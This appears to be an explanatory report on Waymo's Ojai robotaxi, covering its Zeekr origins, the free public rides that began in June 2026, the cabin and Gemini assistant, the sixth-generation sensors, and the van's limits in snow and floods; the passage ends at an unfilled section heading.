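# Waymo's Ojai robotaxi and its first public rides in May 2026

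## What is the Ojai, and what began on 28 May 2026?

The Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi") is an electric four-seat minivan that the American company Waymo uses as a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying or invited passengers. Waymo developed it with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. On 28 May 2026 Waymo announced that selected members of the public would soon get free rides in the van in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. These rides began in June. On 19 August Waymo opened the van to all its riders in the three cities (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

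Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. It started in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project, took its present name in 2016 and launched its driverless ride-hailing service in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). A customer orders a ride in a phone app, and a car with an empty driver's seat arrives. Waymo develops the sensors, computer and software that do the driving, which it calls the Waymo Driver, but it does not build cars from scratch. The sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Engineers class such a system as Level 4, meaning it does all the driving, but only under defined conditions. The fifth-generation Driver runs Waymo's Jaguar cars, and the sixth-generation Driver first carried the public in the Ojai.

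Before the Ojai, Waymo installed its self-driving system in cars that other companies had designed for human drivers, a practice the industry calls retrofitting. It began its services with the Chrysler Pacifica, a hybrid minivan, and moved in 2018 to the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV, according to WIRED's *Here Comes Ojai, Waymo’s New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* (2026). Retrofitting is a quick way to build a fleet because the car already exists, but the cabin is still designed around a human driver.

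A ride-hailing vehicle is designed for its passengers and for the company that has to clean, charge and repair it. When Waymo (2021) first described the Zeekr van, it listed a flat floor, a low step, generous legroom and no pillar between the front and rear doors. By 2026 it was also advertising quicker charging, an easier-to-clean cabin and a modular design that simplifies repairs.

The Ojai is only partly purpose-built, although several outlets called it Waymo's first purpose-built robotaxi. Bloomberg News' *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides* uses the phrase "more purpose-built", which is about right. The van is a heavily modified version of a Zeekr electric vehicle, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time*. *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name* (George, 2026) reported that it shares much of its hardware with other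 Zeekr models, although Zeekr makes this one for Waymo alone. It has a steering wheel. Zeekr ships the base vehicle from China, and Waymo then installs the driving system in Arizona.

### From partnership to driverless van, 2021–2026

Geely and Waymo announced their partnership on 28 December 2021. Zeekr's research centre in Gothenburg, Sweden, would design and develop the vehicle, according to Caixin's *Chinese Automaker Chosen for Waymo’s Self-Driving Car Fleet* (2021). Zeekr had delivered its first car only that October. Waymo gave no launch date but said the vans would be on American roads "in the years to come". It also said that riders would one day sit in an interior without a steering wheel or pedals.

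A prototype at a Los Angeles event in 2022 had no steering wheel, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo is rebranding its Zeekr robotaxi*. The version Waymo put on the road has one. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go* (2026) attributed the change to US regulations. A Waymo spokesperson has since said Waymo might one day remove the wheel to make room for a fifth passenger.

Waymo began testing the van on public streets in 2024. Its tests in the Phoenix area used safety drivers, who sit at the wheel ready to take over. In January 2025, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, Waymo named the van the Zeekr RT and showed its 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The van had the same number of each sensor at its launch sixteen months later, so Waymo seems to have settled the basic sensor layout early and spent the remaining time on testing, software and permits.

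One of those permits came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether a driverless vehicle may use the state's roads. It authorised the van on 21 November 2025, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

Waymo was running driverless Ojais in all three launch cities before the public could ride in them. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that it was beginning fully autonomous operation with the sixth-generation Driver on the Ojai. Employees and their guests would keep taking trips in the van, now with no one at the wheel. These trips were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to CNET's *Waymo Begins Fully Autonomous Operations With 6th-Generation Tech*. Waymo also started running the vans without safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2026, before the public rides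 began, according to ABC15's *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with Ojai vehicles in Phoenix*.

### Why "Ojai" and no longer "Zeekr"

In January 2026, again at CES, Waymo dropped the name Zeekr RT and renamed the van Ojai, after a small town in Ventura County, California, known for art and wellness. Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli told George that the company changed the name because American consumers do not know the Zeekr brand well. A Waymo representative told TechCrunch that the van might greet passengers with "Oh, hi" and their first name, a pun on the new name.

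Critics thought Waymo chose the new name mainly to get rid of the old one. CleanTechnica, a trade site, inferred that Waymo was uneasy about being publicly linked with a Chinese carmaker, even though it was buying that company's vans. In February, *Waymo Renames Its New Driverless Cars*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, made the harsher claim that the new name obscures Zeekr's connections to the Chinese Communist Party. It cited a Business Insider report that had called the renaming a "deliberate step" to remove references to Zeekr. At a Senate hearing that same week, Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that the company seemed to be "getting in bed with China". Peña replied that the vans arrive with no connectivity and that Waymo installs its driving system in America.

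Both readings could be true, since a brand can be a poor selling point both because nobody knows it and because it is Chinese. Bonelli's explanation covers only the first reason. Waymo did not conceal the manufacturer, since Bonelli told George at the same show that Zeekr makes the vans in China. But Waymo's own publicity changed. It put Geely in the headline of its 2021 announcement, while its May 2026 launch post named its factory in Mesa, Arizona, and mentioned neither Geely nor Zeekr. So the critics have a point about the effect of the new name, whatever Waymo's motive was.

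### What Waymo offered, and to whom

Waymo made the announcement in a blog post, *Same Driver, new vehicle*. Bloomberg published its story on the announcement at 3 p.m. UTC (8 a.m. in California) on Thursday 28 May, according to the timestamp on Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026).

Waymo limited the offer to "select riders" in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. To be considered, people had to download the Waymo app and sign up as Trusted Testers, who try new services early and give feedback. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in San Francisco* (2021) had introduced the programme nearly five years earlier as a research programme for residents of that city. In early 2022, Trusted Testers were among the first people to ride there with nobody at the wheel.

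Signing up registered a rider's interest but did not guarantee access. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said the company would bring in riders gradually, beginning with those who had opted in to try its newest services, according to Phoenix New Times' *You’ll soon be able to ride Waymo’s new Ojai model robotaxi*. The newspaper could not determine how many people in Phoenix would get a ride. ABC15 later described the entire period up to August as invitation-only. Lee and Jetha (2026) explain in *Waymo Launches Spacious Ojai Robotaxi in Major Cities. We Tested It* that riders with access could choose the Ojai or the Jaguar, or let Waymo match them with a vehicle.

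Rides in the Ojai were free "for a limited time", while riders in the Jaguars still paid. Waymo presented the free rides as a way to gather feedback, though it also did not yet have permission to charge for Ojai rides in California.

Waymo started with a small fleet of about 100 Ojai vans. OKDiario credited that figure to the Los Angeles Times, whose 28 May report, also published in the Miami Herald as *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026), put the number at "around 100 Ojai vehicles". A Waymo spokesperson separately told Lee and Jetha of Business Insider that the company would start with 100 Ojais across the cities. Quartz, citing CNBC, gave Waymo's total fleet as roughly 4,000, so about one vehicle in forty was an Ojai. An even split would have put about 33 in each city.

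### Did the public ride on 28 May?

Public rides in the Ojai almost certainly did not begin on 28 May 2026, although some coverage gave that impression. Engadget's *Ojai is Waymo's new driverless vehicle* reported that the vans "have begun picking up passengers", and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* also treated the service as running. Awan (2026) used the headline *Waymo starts public rides with new Ojai robotaxi* but reported in the same article that the first riders would come "in the coming weeks".

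That second phrase comes from the opening sentence of Waymo's post. WIRED wrote "in the next few weeks", and Lee and Jetha wrote "over the next several weeks". Phoenix New Times got the most specific answer when it asked about timing. Waymo gave no start date, but Karp said the company looked forward to serving riders in June. On 10 July, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) confirmed that the first pickups took place "last month".

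So Waymo made the announcement on 28 May, and public rides began sometime in June, though none of these reports gives the exact day. People from outside Waymo had ridden in the van before then, but as guests. Employees had been bringing guests along for months, and on Friday 22 May Lee and Jetha rode through San Francisco with a Waymo spokesperson.

### Waymo's size, and what the launch was for

At the time of the announcement, Waymo counted more than 20 million driverless trips in "11+ cities". Many of those trips were recent. The Next Web reported over 500,000 paid rides a week, and at 500,000 a week, 20 million trips take forty weeks. The number of cities had also grown fast from the five Bonelli mentioned in January. Waymo's announcements show that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando joined in February and Nashville in April, and Miami had opened as well. The Next Web counted ten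 metropolitan areas in May, but its list leaves out Nashville. Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year.

A hundred vans offering free rides could do little directly to meet that target. Karp told Phoenix New Times that Waymo wanted to learn from the first rides by getting feedback on the vehicle, how well it drove and the support riders received, so it could improve them before more people rode. Waymo planned to offer rides next in Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego, and to open them more widely later in the year.

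Waymo was preparing its Arizona factory to equip tens of thousands of vehicles a year, beginning with the Ojai. It expected the sixth-generation Driver to cost less and to handle snowier cities than its existing cars could serve. The first rides could not test the claim about snow because, as Bloomberg News pointed out, Waymo had chosen familiar places with favourable weather and traffic.

In the days before the announcement, Waymo had also suspended service in several cities after cars drove into floodwater, and had taken its fleet off freeways because of trouble around construction zones. Phoenix New Times warned readers that free rides in the new van would stay on surface streets for the time being.

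## What is the vehicle like to ride in?

A trip in the Ojai follows nearly the same steps as one in Waymo's Jaguars. The main differences are the doors, which open by themselves, and the amount of room inside. Reviewers have praised the space, but at least one found the van much less comfortable than the Jaguar.

### Taking a trip

Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan describes the steps of a ride. California's utilities commission must approve the plan before the company can sell driverless rides. The January 2026 version, part of Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), covers both vehicles.

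The app shows the rider a picture of the model that is on its way. When the van reaches the pickup point, its roof display shows two coloured letters. Riders can choose the letters and colour for each trip, and the default letters are their initials. Anyone who still cannot find the van can use the app to make it chime or honk. The back of the roof display shows a boarding symbol so that drivers behind know why the van has stopped.

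The Ojai has a door button, which starts working when the rider unlocks the van in the app or comes close to it. The Jaguar has door handles instead, which release when the car unlocks. The Miami Herald called the Ojai's doors sliding doors, Lee and Jetha wrote that they open "carriage-style", and Waymo calls them "elevator-like". All three descriptions fit a pair of doors that move apart to leave one wide opening, which is possible because the van has no pillar between front and rear. When the door opens, a recorded voice greets the rider by first name.

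Waymo says up to four people can ride, in any seat except the driver's. That means three in the back and one in the front, beside the empty driver's seat and its steering wheel. In California, the account holder must be at least 18, and younger passengers must ride with an adult account holder.

Riders buckle up and press a start button on the screen or in the app. A safety video plays automatically on a person's first trip. If the sensors detect an unfastened belt, the van gives a visual or spoken reminder, and a Waymo employee may talk to the passengers over the speakers.

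The cabin has three large screens, which riders use to set the temperature, choose music and follow the trip. In July Waymo introduced a new screen layout. A person riding alone in the right rear seat now gets the full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two may show only a trip summary or what is playing, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). A setting called Calm Mode dims the screen and removes almost everything except basic trip information. If the person who ordered the ride has a phone set to Spanish or Chinese, the in-car content switches to that language automatically.

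### Getting help and getting out

A button on the screen connects passengers to Rider Support, Waymo's 24-hour help staff. Anyone in the van can use it, even without a Waymo account. Waymo told the California regulator that staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds, which doesn't include the time they take to solve a problem. Riders can also dial 911 from the app. If the van can't finish a trip, support staff can arrange another Waymo to complete it.

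Cameras inside the van let Waymo help in an emergency. The company may also use them to check that the cabin is clean, find lost belongings and see whether passengers are following the rules, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*.

Lee and Jetha needed Rider Support on their test ride in May. They were going to a San Francisco hotel, but the Waymo spokesperson riding with them first entered the wrong address. After the correction, the van stopped twice in the Mission Bay neighbourhood and contacted support. By the time it was ready to continue, they had to return to the depot, so they never reached the hotel. Waymo told them that the van had paused while its driving system confirmed its interpretation of the surroundings. This was a poor result for a demonstration to journalists, but a single ride is little evidence of how often such stops happen.

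Passengers who want to leave early can press "Pull over" on the screen or in the app. The van may not stop at once, because the driving system first looks for a suitable place based on parking laws, open kerb space, traffic and other road users. The rider can cancel the request in the meantime. At the destination, a "Pull ahead" button moves the van to the next permitted stopping place, which is useful if the door would open beside a puddle or a rubbish bin.

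Before passengers step out, the van warns them with a sound and a message if it detects a cyclist, scooter or other road user approaching the door. The roof display shows a symbol on all four sides to tell people nearby that someone is getting out. Unlike the Jaguar's hinged doors, the van's sliding doors do not swing into a cyclist's path, but the warning is still useful because a passenger can step into it.

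### Space compared with the Jaguar

The Ojai carries no more people than the Jaguar but gives them considerably more room. Lee and Jetha reported about a foot of extra legroom in the rear. They compared the ride to being in a small Mercedes Sprinter van and noted that the windshield gives a wider view of the road. The floor is flat, so the middle passenger in the back does not have to straddle a hump.

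The Ojai has more cabin space than the Jaguar, though the two are similar in size. Its wheels are near the corners, which leaves a long stretch of flat floor between them, and its tall, boxy body adds headroom. Waymo's launch material gives no exact dimensions, so the best guide is the Zeekr Mix, a closely related minivan for Chinese buyers, which is about 4.69 metres long, 2.00 metres wide and 1.76 metres high. The Mix's wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, is about 3.01 metres, or 64% of its length. Reports give the same percentage for the Ojai. A van of this size should fit the kerbs and depot spaces that Waymo's Jaguars already use.

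The Miami Herald reported that the Ojai has more cargo space than Waymo's existing vehicles, but Waymo told Lee and Jetha that the trunks are similar. The two reporters tested this with two checked suitcases and four carry-ons. The trunk looked small, but it held both checked bags upright with two carry-ons on top, whereas the Jaguar had struggled with three bags. The other two carry-ons went in the passenger area, where Lee, who is 5 feet 10 inches tall, could sit with one in front of his legs.

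The most likely explanation is that the trunks have similar official volumes but different shapes, and the Ojai's extra height makes it easier to stack suitcases. For airport trips, usable space matters more than official volume. But the test party had only three people, and four passengers with a large suitcase each would have less spare floor space.

### Battery, motor and charging

The best-supported figures for the Ojai are a 93 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery and a single 200-kilowatt (268-horsepower) motor driving the rear wheels. ArenaEV reported all of these in May, and US certification documents list the same battery capacity and horsepower. InsideEVs had earlier reported a 76 kWh battery. That is the size of one of the batteries in the Zeekr Mix, so the earlier reports may have assumed that the two vans shared it.

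The Ojai has no official range figure. InsideEVs said range matters less for ride-hailing than for a private car because the trips are short. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) added that low city speeds should let the van go a long way between charges. But a robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning use power even when it is stopped in traffic, so hours of service per charge are a better measure for a fleet operator than miles.

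A battery's running time is its capacity divided by the average power the van uses. If driving, cooling and computing together used 6 kilowatts on average, a full 93 kWh battery would last about 15 hours and a 76 kWh one about 13. At 9 kilowatts, they would last about 10 and 8 hours. These power levels are only illustrations, and an operator would recharge before the battery was empty, but the larger battery could add roughly two hours of work to each full charge.

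Charging speed matters too, because a van cannot earn fares while it is plugged in. CleanTechnica and InsideEVs both reported an 800-volt electrical system, which InsideEVs called a significant upgrade from the Jaguar. At the same current, an 800-volt system charges with twice the power of a 400-volt one. Adding 60 kWh takes 36 minutes at 100 kilowatts and 18 minutes at 200, so a van that charged twice a day would gain 36 minutes for rides. The actual gain depends on the charger and on how much power the battery can accept as it fills. The voltage is also less certain than the battery size, since an earlier version of the van reportedly used a 400-volt battery.

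The motor probably affects the Ojai's working hours less than cleaning and repairs do. Its 268 horsepower is ample for city streets and enough for freeways, and one motor needs less maintenance than two. Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* described the Ojai as central to Waymo's growth, which depends partly on keeping each van in service. The easy-to-clean cabin and modular design help with that, but Waymo has not said how many hours a day an Ojai operates.

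### The Gemini voice assistant

In July 2026 Waymo added Gemini, Google's conversational AI assistant, to the Ojai as an early-access feature. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* that all Ojai riders could use it by 24 August. Waymo did not add it to the Jaguars.

A rider presses the Gemini icon on the screen and speaks. Gemini can change the temperature, control music and other media, and give the destination and expected arrival time. It can also explain how Waymo works, recommend a nearby coffee shop or talk about a monument outside the window. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi* also mentioned help with learning a language, but was not very impressed by voice control of the climate, saying that adjusting it by hand had never been a struggle.

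Gemini does not drive the van. Waymo says Gemini runs independently of the Waymo Driver, has no access to real-time driving data and cannot control the route. As a partial exception, a rider can ask Gemini to request a pullover.

This separation limits the harm a misheard command can do. Gemini might set the wrong temperature or request an unwanted stop, but it could not steer the van or send it to another address. The separation also makes Gemini less useful when something goes wrong, because without live driving data it presumably cannot explain why the van has stopped in the middle of a street. A worried passenger would do better to call Rider Support.

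Waymo says Gemini stays inactive until a rider chooses to use it. The company released it as a beta, an unfinished version it expects to improve.

### What riders liked and disliked

Lee and Jetha enjoyed their ride despite the two stops. They called the interior plush and thought the van would suit airport travellers, parents with children and people who work during the ride. Their main complaint was that Waymo had not added a fifth passenger seat.

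A San Francisco customer strongly disagreed in *Waymo Ojai*, a review for the travel site TravelSort. The reviewer had expected a Jaguar but got an Ojai. The seat material felt scratchy and cheap next to the Jaguar's smooth leather, and the front seat reclined less. The sound system was so tinny that the reviewer turned the music off. The suspension was the worst part. The reviewer felt "every bump and pothole" and, being prone to motion sickness, could not work on a phone or laptop, which had been possible in the Jaguar.

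The two accounts mostly cover different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lee and Jetha were testing space and luggage on a ride with a company spokesperson. The TravelSort reviewer was an ordinary customer who cared about the seats, the sound and the smoothness of the ride. The reviewers do disagree about the quality of the interior and about whether the van is a good place to work, since a roomy cabin does not help a passenger who feels sick when reading.

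In *Waymo Rolls Out the Ojai!* (2026), CleanTechnica judged from a photograph that the interior was a little less luxurious than expected, but thought the van looked friendlier to riders than the Jaguar. More enthusiastic descriptions sometimes come close to advertising. In *Say Hello to Ojai, the Latest Addition to Waymo’s Fleet*, a post on the Petersen museum's website, Lucero used Waymo's own phrase for the van, "a living room on wheels".

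The TravelSort reviewer also objected to having no choice of vehicle. The first invited riders were supposed to be able to choose, but from August Waymo matched riders with whichever vehicle was available nearby. Waymo said it would eventually let riders choose, according to Electrek. Until then, someone who gets carsick in the Ojai cannot be sure of getting a different vehicle.

### Did Waymo act on the feedback?

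Waymo appears to have published no findings from the free rides, such as survey results, common complaints or changes it made in response. In August a spokesperson told ABC15 that Waymo had used early riders' input "to refine the Ojai experience", but did not give any examples.

Waymo added the new screen layout and Gemini in July, while it was still offering free rides. On 6 October, it announced a silver version of the Ojai with soft leatherette seats, carpet, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger. It planned to use this version first in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

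The new seats address the complaint about scratchy upholstery, but Waymo did not say that riders had asked for them. It is also doubtful that the free rides prompted the redesign, because they began in June and four months is a short time to design new seats, find a supplier and start fitting them. Waymo may have planned the silver version earlier and used the feedback only to confirm its choices. The announcement did not mention the suspension or the sound system.

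## How does the sixth-generation Driver see the road?

The sixth-generation Driver combines readings from its cameras, lidars and radars with a detailed map, which its software uses to steer, accelerate and brake. Microphones pick up sounds such as sirens. The system has 17 fewer sensors than the one on Waymo's Jaguars, yet Waymo says it works better and in harsher weather. That claim is hardest to check for snow, because although Waymo has tested in snowy places for years, by early December 2026 it had apparently not reported any driverless passenger trips on snow-covered roads.

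### From sensor readings to driving

The Driver starts with a map. Waymo began driving around Denver in September 2025 to test its system and collect 3D data on the streets (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). The software can use a map to identify the type of road ahead, but the sensors have to find anything new or moving, such as a lorry that parked there five minutes ago.

Self-driving software repeats the same few steps many times a second, each time with new sensor readings. It first merges the readings into one description of the surroundings, with the position, size, speed and type of each object. Then it predicts where the moving objects could go over the next few seconds. It compares paths the vehicle could take, chooses one that is legal and leaves enough room, and turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking commands.

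When a cyclist rides towards a delivery lorry parked in the bike lane, the software has to predict that the cyclist will probably swing out into the Ojai's lane. Detecting the cyclist and projecting their current path isn't enough, because that path ends at the lorry's bumper. With the prediction, the van can slow down and leave a gap, or move over if the next lane is empty. If the cyclist stops instead, the next round of readings will show it and the van can speed up again.

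A mistake at one step affects all the later ones. The software can't predict the movement of a person it failed to detect. A wrong prediction can produce a bad path even when the sensors work perfectly, so better cameras help with only part of the job.

Waymo trains machine-learning models to do this work. When it introduced the sixth-generation hardware in August 2024, it referred to "foundation models that autonomously drive our vehicles". A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Waymo's models learn from the whole fleet, including cars with older sensors, so the company did not have to start from scratch. It expected to reach driverless operation in about half the time, but did not give a baseline. It reached driverless operation in February 2026, 18 months after the announcement, but without a baseline outsiders can't tell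 whether it met its forecast.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes giving the company's existing models richer inputs so that they could tell snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart. In a February 2026 post, Waymo wrote that "lightweight, powerful" models extract information from each sensor and adjust how the sensors perform as conditions change. It had also moved more of the processing onto chips of its own design. Neither post gives the models' size, explains how they divide prediction from planning or, more importantly for a passenger, reports an error rate.

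### What each sensor contributes

Cameras provide most of the information about what things on the road mean, and they are the only sensors on the van that can read the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Waymo says the new ones can pick out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at them. But a camera records only the light that reaches it, so darkness, fog, low sun and a dirty lens all make the picture worse. A single image also doesn't measure distance directly, so the software has to estimate it from other clues.

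Lidar measures distance directly by timing its laser pulses. The echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away returns in about 0.2 millionths of a second. Many such measurements make a 3D picture, called a point cloud, by day or night. However, rain, fog, snowflakes and spray can scatter the pulses, and highly reflective signs can distort the picture around them. Waymo says that, to reduce both problems, it redesigned how its lidar illuminates a scene and processes the echoes. It says the new version can see through heavy spray on freeways.

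The van also has short-range lidars for the area close to its body. Waymo uses them to accurately measure the distance to objects in the camera images. Accuracy matters most when the van passes close to a pedestrian or a parked car whose door is opening, because an error of a few centimetres could cause a collision.

Radar does the same job with radio waves. It measures distance from the echo's delay and speed from the change in the echo's frequency, so it can show at once that a car ahead is braking. Rain and snow block radio waves much less than they block light. Ordinary car radar can locate an object but doesn't show its shape very well, and stray reflections can make it detect objects that aren't there. Waymo uses imaging radar, which builds a denser picture of the distance, speed and size of objects. The company says new algorithms have improved this radar in rain and snow.

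The microphones around the roof dome, which Waymo calls "external audio receivers", or EARs, detect sirens and railway crossings. Waymo says they can often detect which way a siren is moving before the vehicle comes into view. They don't help with an ambulance that has its lights on but its siren off. Waymo placed the microphones to reduce wind noise, which gets worse with speed.

The reason to combine these sensors is that they tend to fail in different conditions. Glare that ruins a camera image has little effect on lidar or radar, and Waymo relies on both when a camera's view is poor. Tesla uses only cameras, so it lacks that backup. But the sensors can't fully replace one another. Thick snowfall degrades both cameras and lidar, and radar, which works best in those conditions, cannot read a traffic light.

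Waymo says the sensors have overlapping views reaching up to 500 metres. At 65 miles per hour, a van takes about 17 seconds to cover that distance, which is ample time to stop. Waymo did not specify the object or the weather, which matters because a lorry on a clear day is much easier to detect at 500 metres than a person in dark clothes at night.

### Fewer sensors, sharper cameras

The sixth-generation Driver has fewer than half as many cameras as its predecessor. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* put the overall reduction in sensors at 42%, not counting microphones.

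| Sensor | Fifth generation (Jaguar) | Sixth generation (Ojai) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | −16 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | −17 |

A reduction of 17 from 40 is 42.5%, so Electrek's figure is right. Nearly all of the reduction comes from using fewer cameras, which Waymo attributes to a new 17-megapixel image sensor. A megapixel is a million image points. Waymo says it would have needed more cameras with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors.

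If all 13 cameras have the new sensor, as Waymo implies but does not state outright, they capture a total of 221 megapixels. Matching that would take about 28 cameras with 8 megapixels each, or about 44 with 5 megapixels each.

Designers can use the extra pixels to give each camera a wider view, so that fewer cameras cover the full circle around the van, or they can keep the view the same and make out distant objects better. With the same angle of view, an object can be about 46% farther from a 17-megapixel camera than from an 8-megapixel one and still cover the same number of pixels. (The gain is the square root of 17/8, because the pixels spread across both the width and the height of the image.) Widening each camera's view so that fewer are needed reduces some of that gain in range.

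Having fewer cameras also makes each one more important. If the cameras shared the view equally, losing one of 29 would remove about 3% of it, and losing one of 13 would remove about 8%. Real cameras overlap and some matter more than others, so these figures are only a rough guide. The vehicle also has fewer vantage points. Two cameras at different corners may see past different sides of a parked lorry, which a single sharper camera can't do.

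Waymo says it kept the backups that matter for safety, and that the new cameras outperform the old set despite being fewer. It could be right, since image quality and placement matter as well as the number of cameras, but the comparisons are Waymo's own. The company has published a side-by-side picture in which its camera shows far more detail than a traditional automotive one. The picture fairly illustrates resolution, but it doesn't show how well the whole system detects people when one camera has failed, which a buyer or regulator would want to know.

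With so few cameras, keeping them clean is essential, and a robotaxi spends long periods outdoors with nobody to look after it. Electrek listed water-repellent coatings and mechanical cleaning among the van's defences, and Waymo's 2025 post also mentioned heating elements. When Waymo showed its cars in Denver in September 2025, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that newer versions on their way to the city would have tiny wipers to clear rain, snow and sleet off the sensors. The vehicle on display didn't have them yet. Waymo can change the cleaning parts to suit the climate, so an Ojai in Denver may have different equipment from one in Phoenix, but none of these parts helps with snow that is still in the air.

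The same system is meant to work on other vehicles. In July 2026 Waymo began testing it on the Hyundai IONIQ 5, an electric SUV, with a specialist on board, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo rearranges the sensors to suit each body shape, so results from the Ojai won't automatically apply to other vehicles.

### When the van cannot continue

With nobody at the wheel to take over, the software has to bring the vehicle to safety itself when something goes wrong. California's regulations use the term "minimal risk condition" for the low-risk state a vehicle enters when its driving system fails. Waymo told California's utilities commission in January 2026 that its vehicles can also enter this state when they encounter conditions outside their operational design domain, the set of places, roads, speeds and weather they are designed and permitted to operate in.

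In practice this often means pulling over, and the software picks the place the way it does when a passenger asks to get out early. The van can also request help from Waymo's Remote Assistance staff, who look at the camera feeds and send back information or suggestions, such as a route around an obstruction or a way to make a multi-point turn. Waymo describes this as advice to the system, which still does the driving. Staff can also play messages through the outside speakers, including one that asks other drivers to back up and make room. If the van still can't move, a roadside crew can retrieve it.

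Stopping may be the safest choice for one car but still disrupt traffic for others. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo robotaxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. Waymo then paused its service in the city. Standing water is difficult for these sensors because they mostly register its surface, but the danger depends on its depth.

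Five days after that report, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo paused service across the Bay Area because severe storms and unusually high tides were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the decision was sensible, and Waymo's California filing allows for it. But it also means that some of the system's performance in bad weather depends on people at Waymo deciding when to keep the cars off the road. Neither report identified the model of the cars, so the floods aren't evidence against the Ojai in particular.

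The operating domain in the California filing covers freeways and city streets, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The software tends to slow the car as rain or fog gets heavier. In November the state narrowed that domain by ordering Waymo off freeways, at least temporarily. Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). ABC News reported that three cars had entered an active construction zone and that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they set up a blockade. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

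These incidents may have had little to do with the sensors. Cones and patrol cars are large, bright objects that cameras and lidar should detect easily. It is harder to work out that a particular arrangement of them means the road is closed. The news reports don't establish whether detection or interpretation failed, but higher-resolution cameras would not have fixed a failure of interpretation.

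### Can it drive in snow?

Snow makes the road harder to see and much harder to stop on. A vehicle's braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. Typical values of μ are 0.7 on dry road, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice, so a van travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 13 metres to stop on a dry road, 46 on snow and 92 on ice. At 15 miles per hour, the distance on snow falls to about 11 metres. A robotaxi therefore has to recognise a slippery surface early enough to slow down before it needs to brake hard.

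According to Waymo's 2025 post on winter driving, the software identifies snow, slush and ice, and changes the van's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. It also takes cues from how other road users behave. Each vehicle shares what it finds with the rest of the fleet in that city, so one van's skid could warn the others.

Waymo has tested in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and by October 2025 it had collected "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions. On closed courses, it makes vehicles lose traction on ice. It also simulates rare events, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025.

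Waymo's older system can manage cold and light snow, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, an article from November 2025, although Electrek called the Jaguar fleet "effectively a warm-weather operation". The sixth-generation system is meant to handle severe winter conditions. Because it learns from examples, the scarcity of snow in Waymo's driving data is an obstacle. The same article reported that snow often makes up less than 5% of that data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent.

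Snow also makes safety harder to prove. Tens of thousands of miles is enough to find many faults but not to measure how often people get hurt. The crash figures Waymo published in September 2026 imply that human drivers in its comparison have an injury-causing crash about once every 260,000 miles. At that rate, they would average fewer than 0.4 such crashes even in 99,000 miles, the top of the "tens of thousands" range. Humans crash more often in snow, so the true number would be higher, but driving that distance without an injury-causing crash would still prove little. Waymo's published figures come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where snow is rare or absent.

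#### The California exclusion

Waymo's January 2026 filing with California seems to contradict its winter publicity. In the filing, Waymo said it would "not at this time" allow driverless operation of either the Jaguar or the Ojai when snow or ice was widespread on the roadway. In February, it announced that the sixth-generation Driver's new capabilities would let it expand safely into places with "extreme winter weather".

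Both statements can be true, because the filing set out what Waymo would do in California at that time, while the announcement described what the company had designed the system for. Waymo noted that, apart from the map, the terms had not changed since an application that California approved in March 2025, so the limit was not a new assessment of the Ojai. The limit doesn't apply in Colorado, and it concerns widespread snow and ice on the road, not a light flurry.

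The filing still matters because, unlike the announcement, it is a formal commitment to a regulator. If Waymo had been ready to run driverless vans on snowy roads, it could have asked California to drop the limit, though it had little commercial reason to, since few of its Californian customers ever see snow. But it was also being cautious elsewhere. Waymo said in *From the road* (2025), published that November as it started driving in Minneapolis, that it was still validating the new Driver for snow and ice.

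#### What Denver has shown

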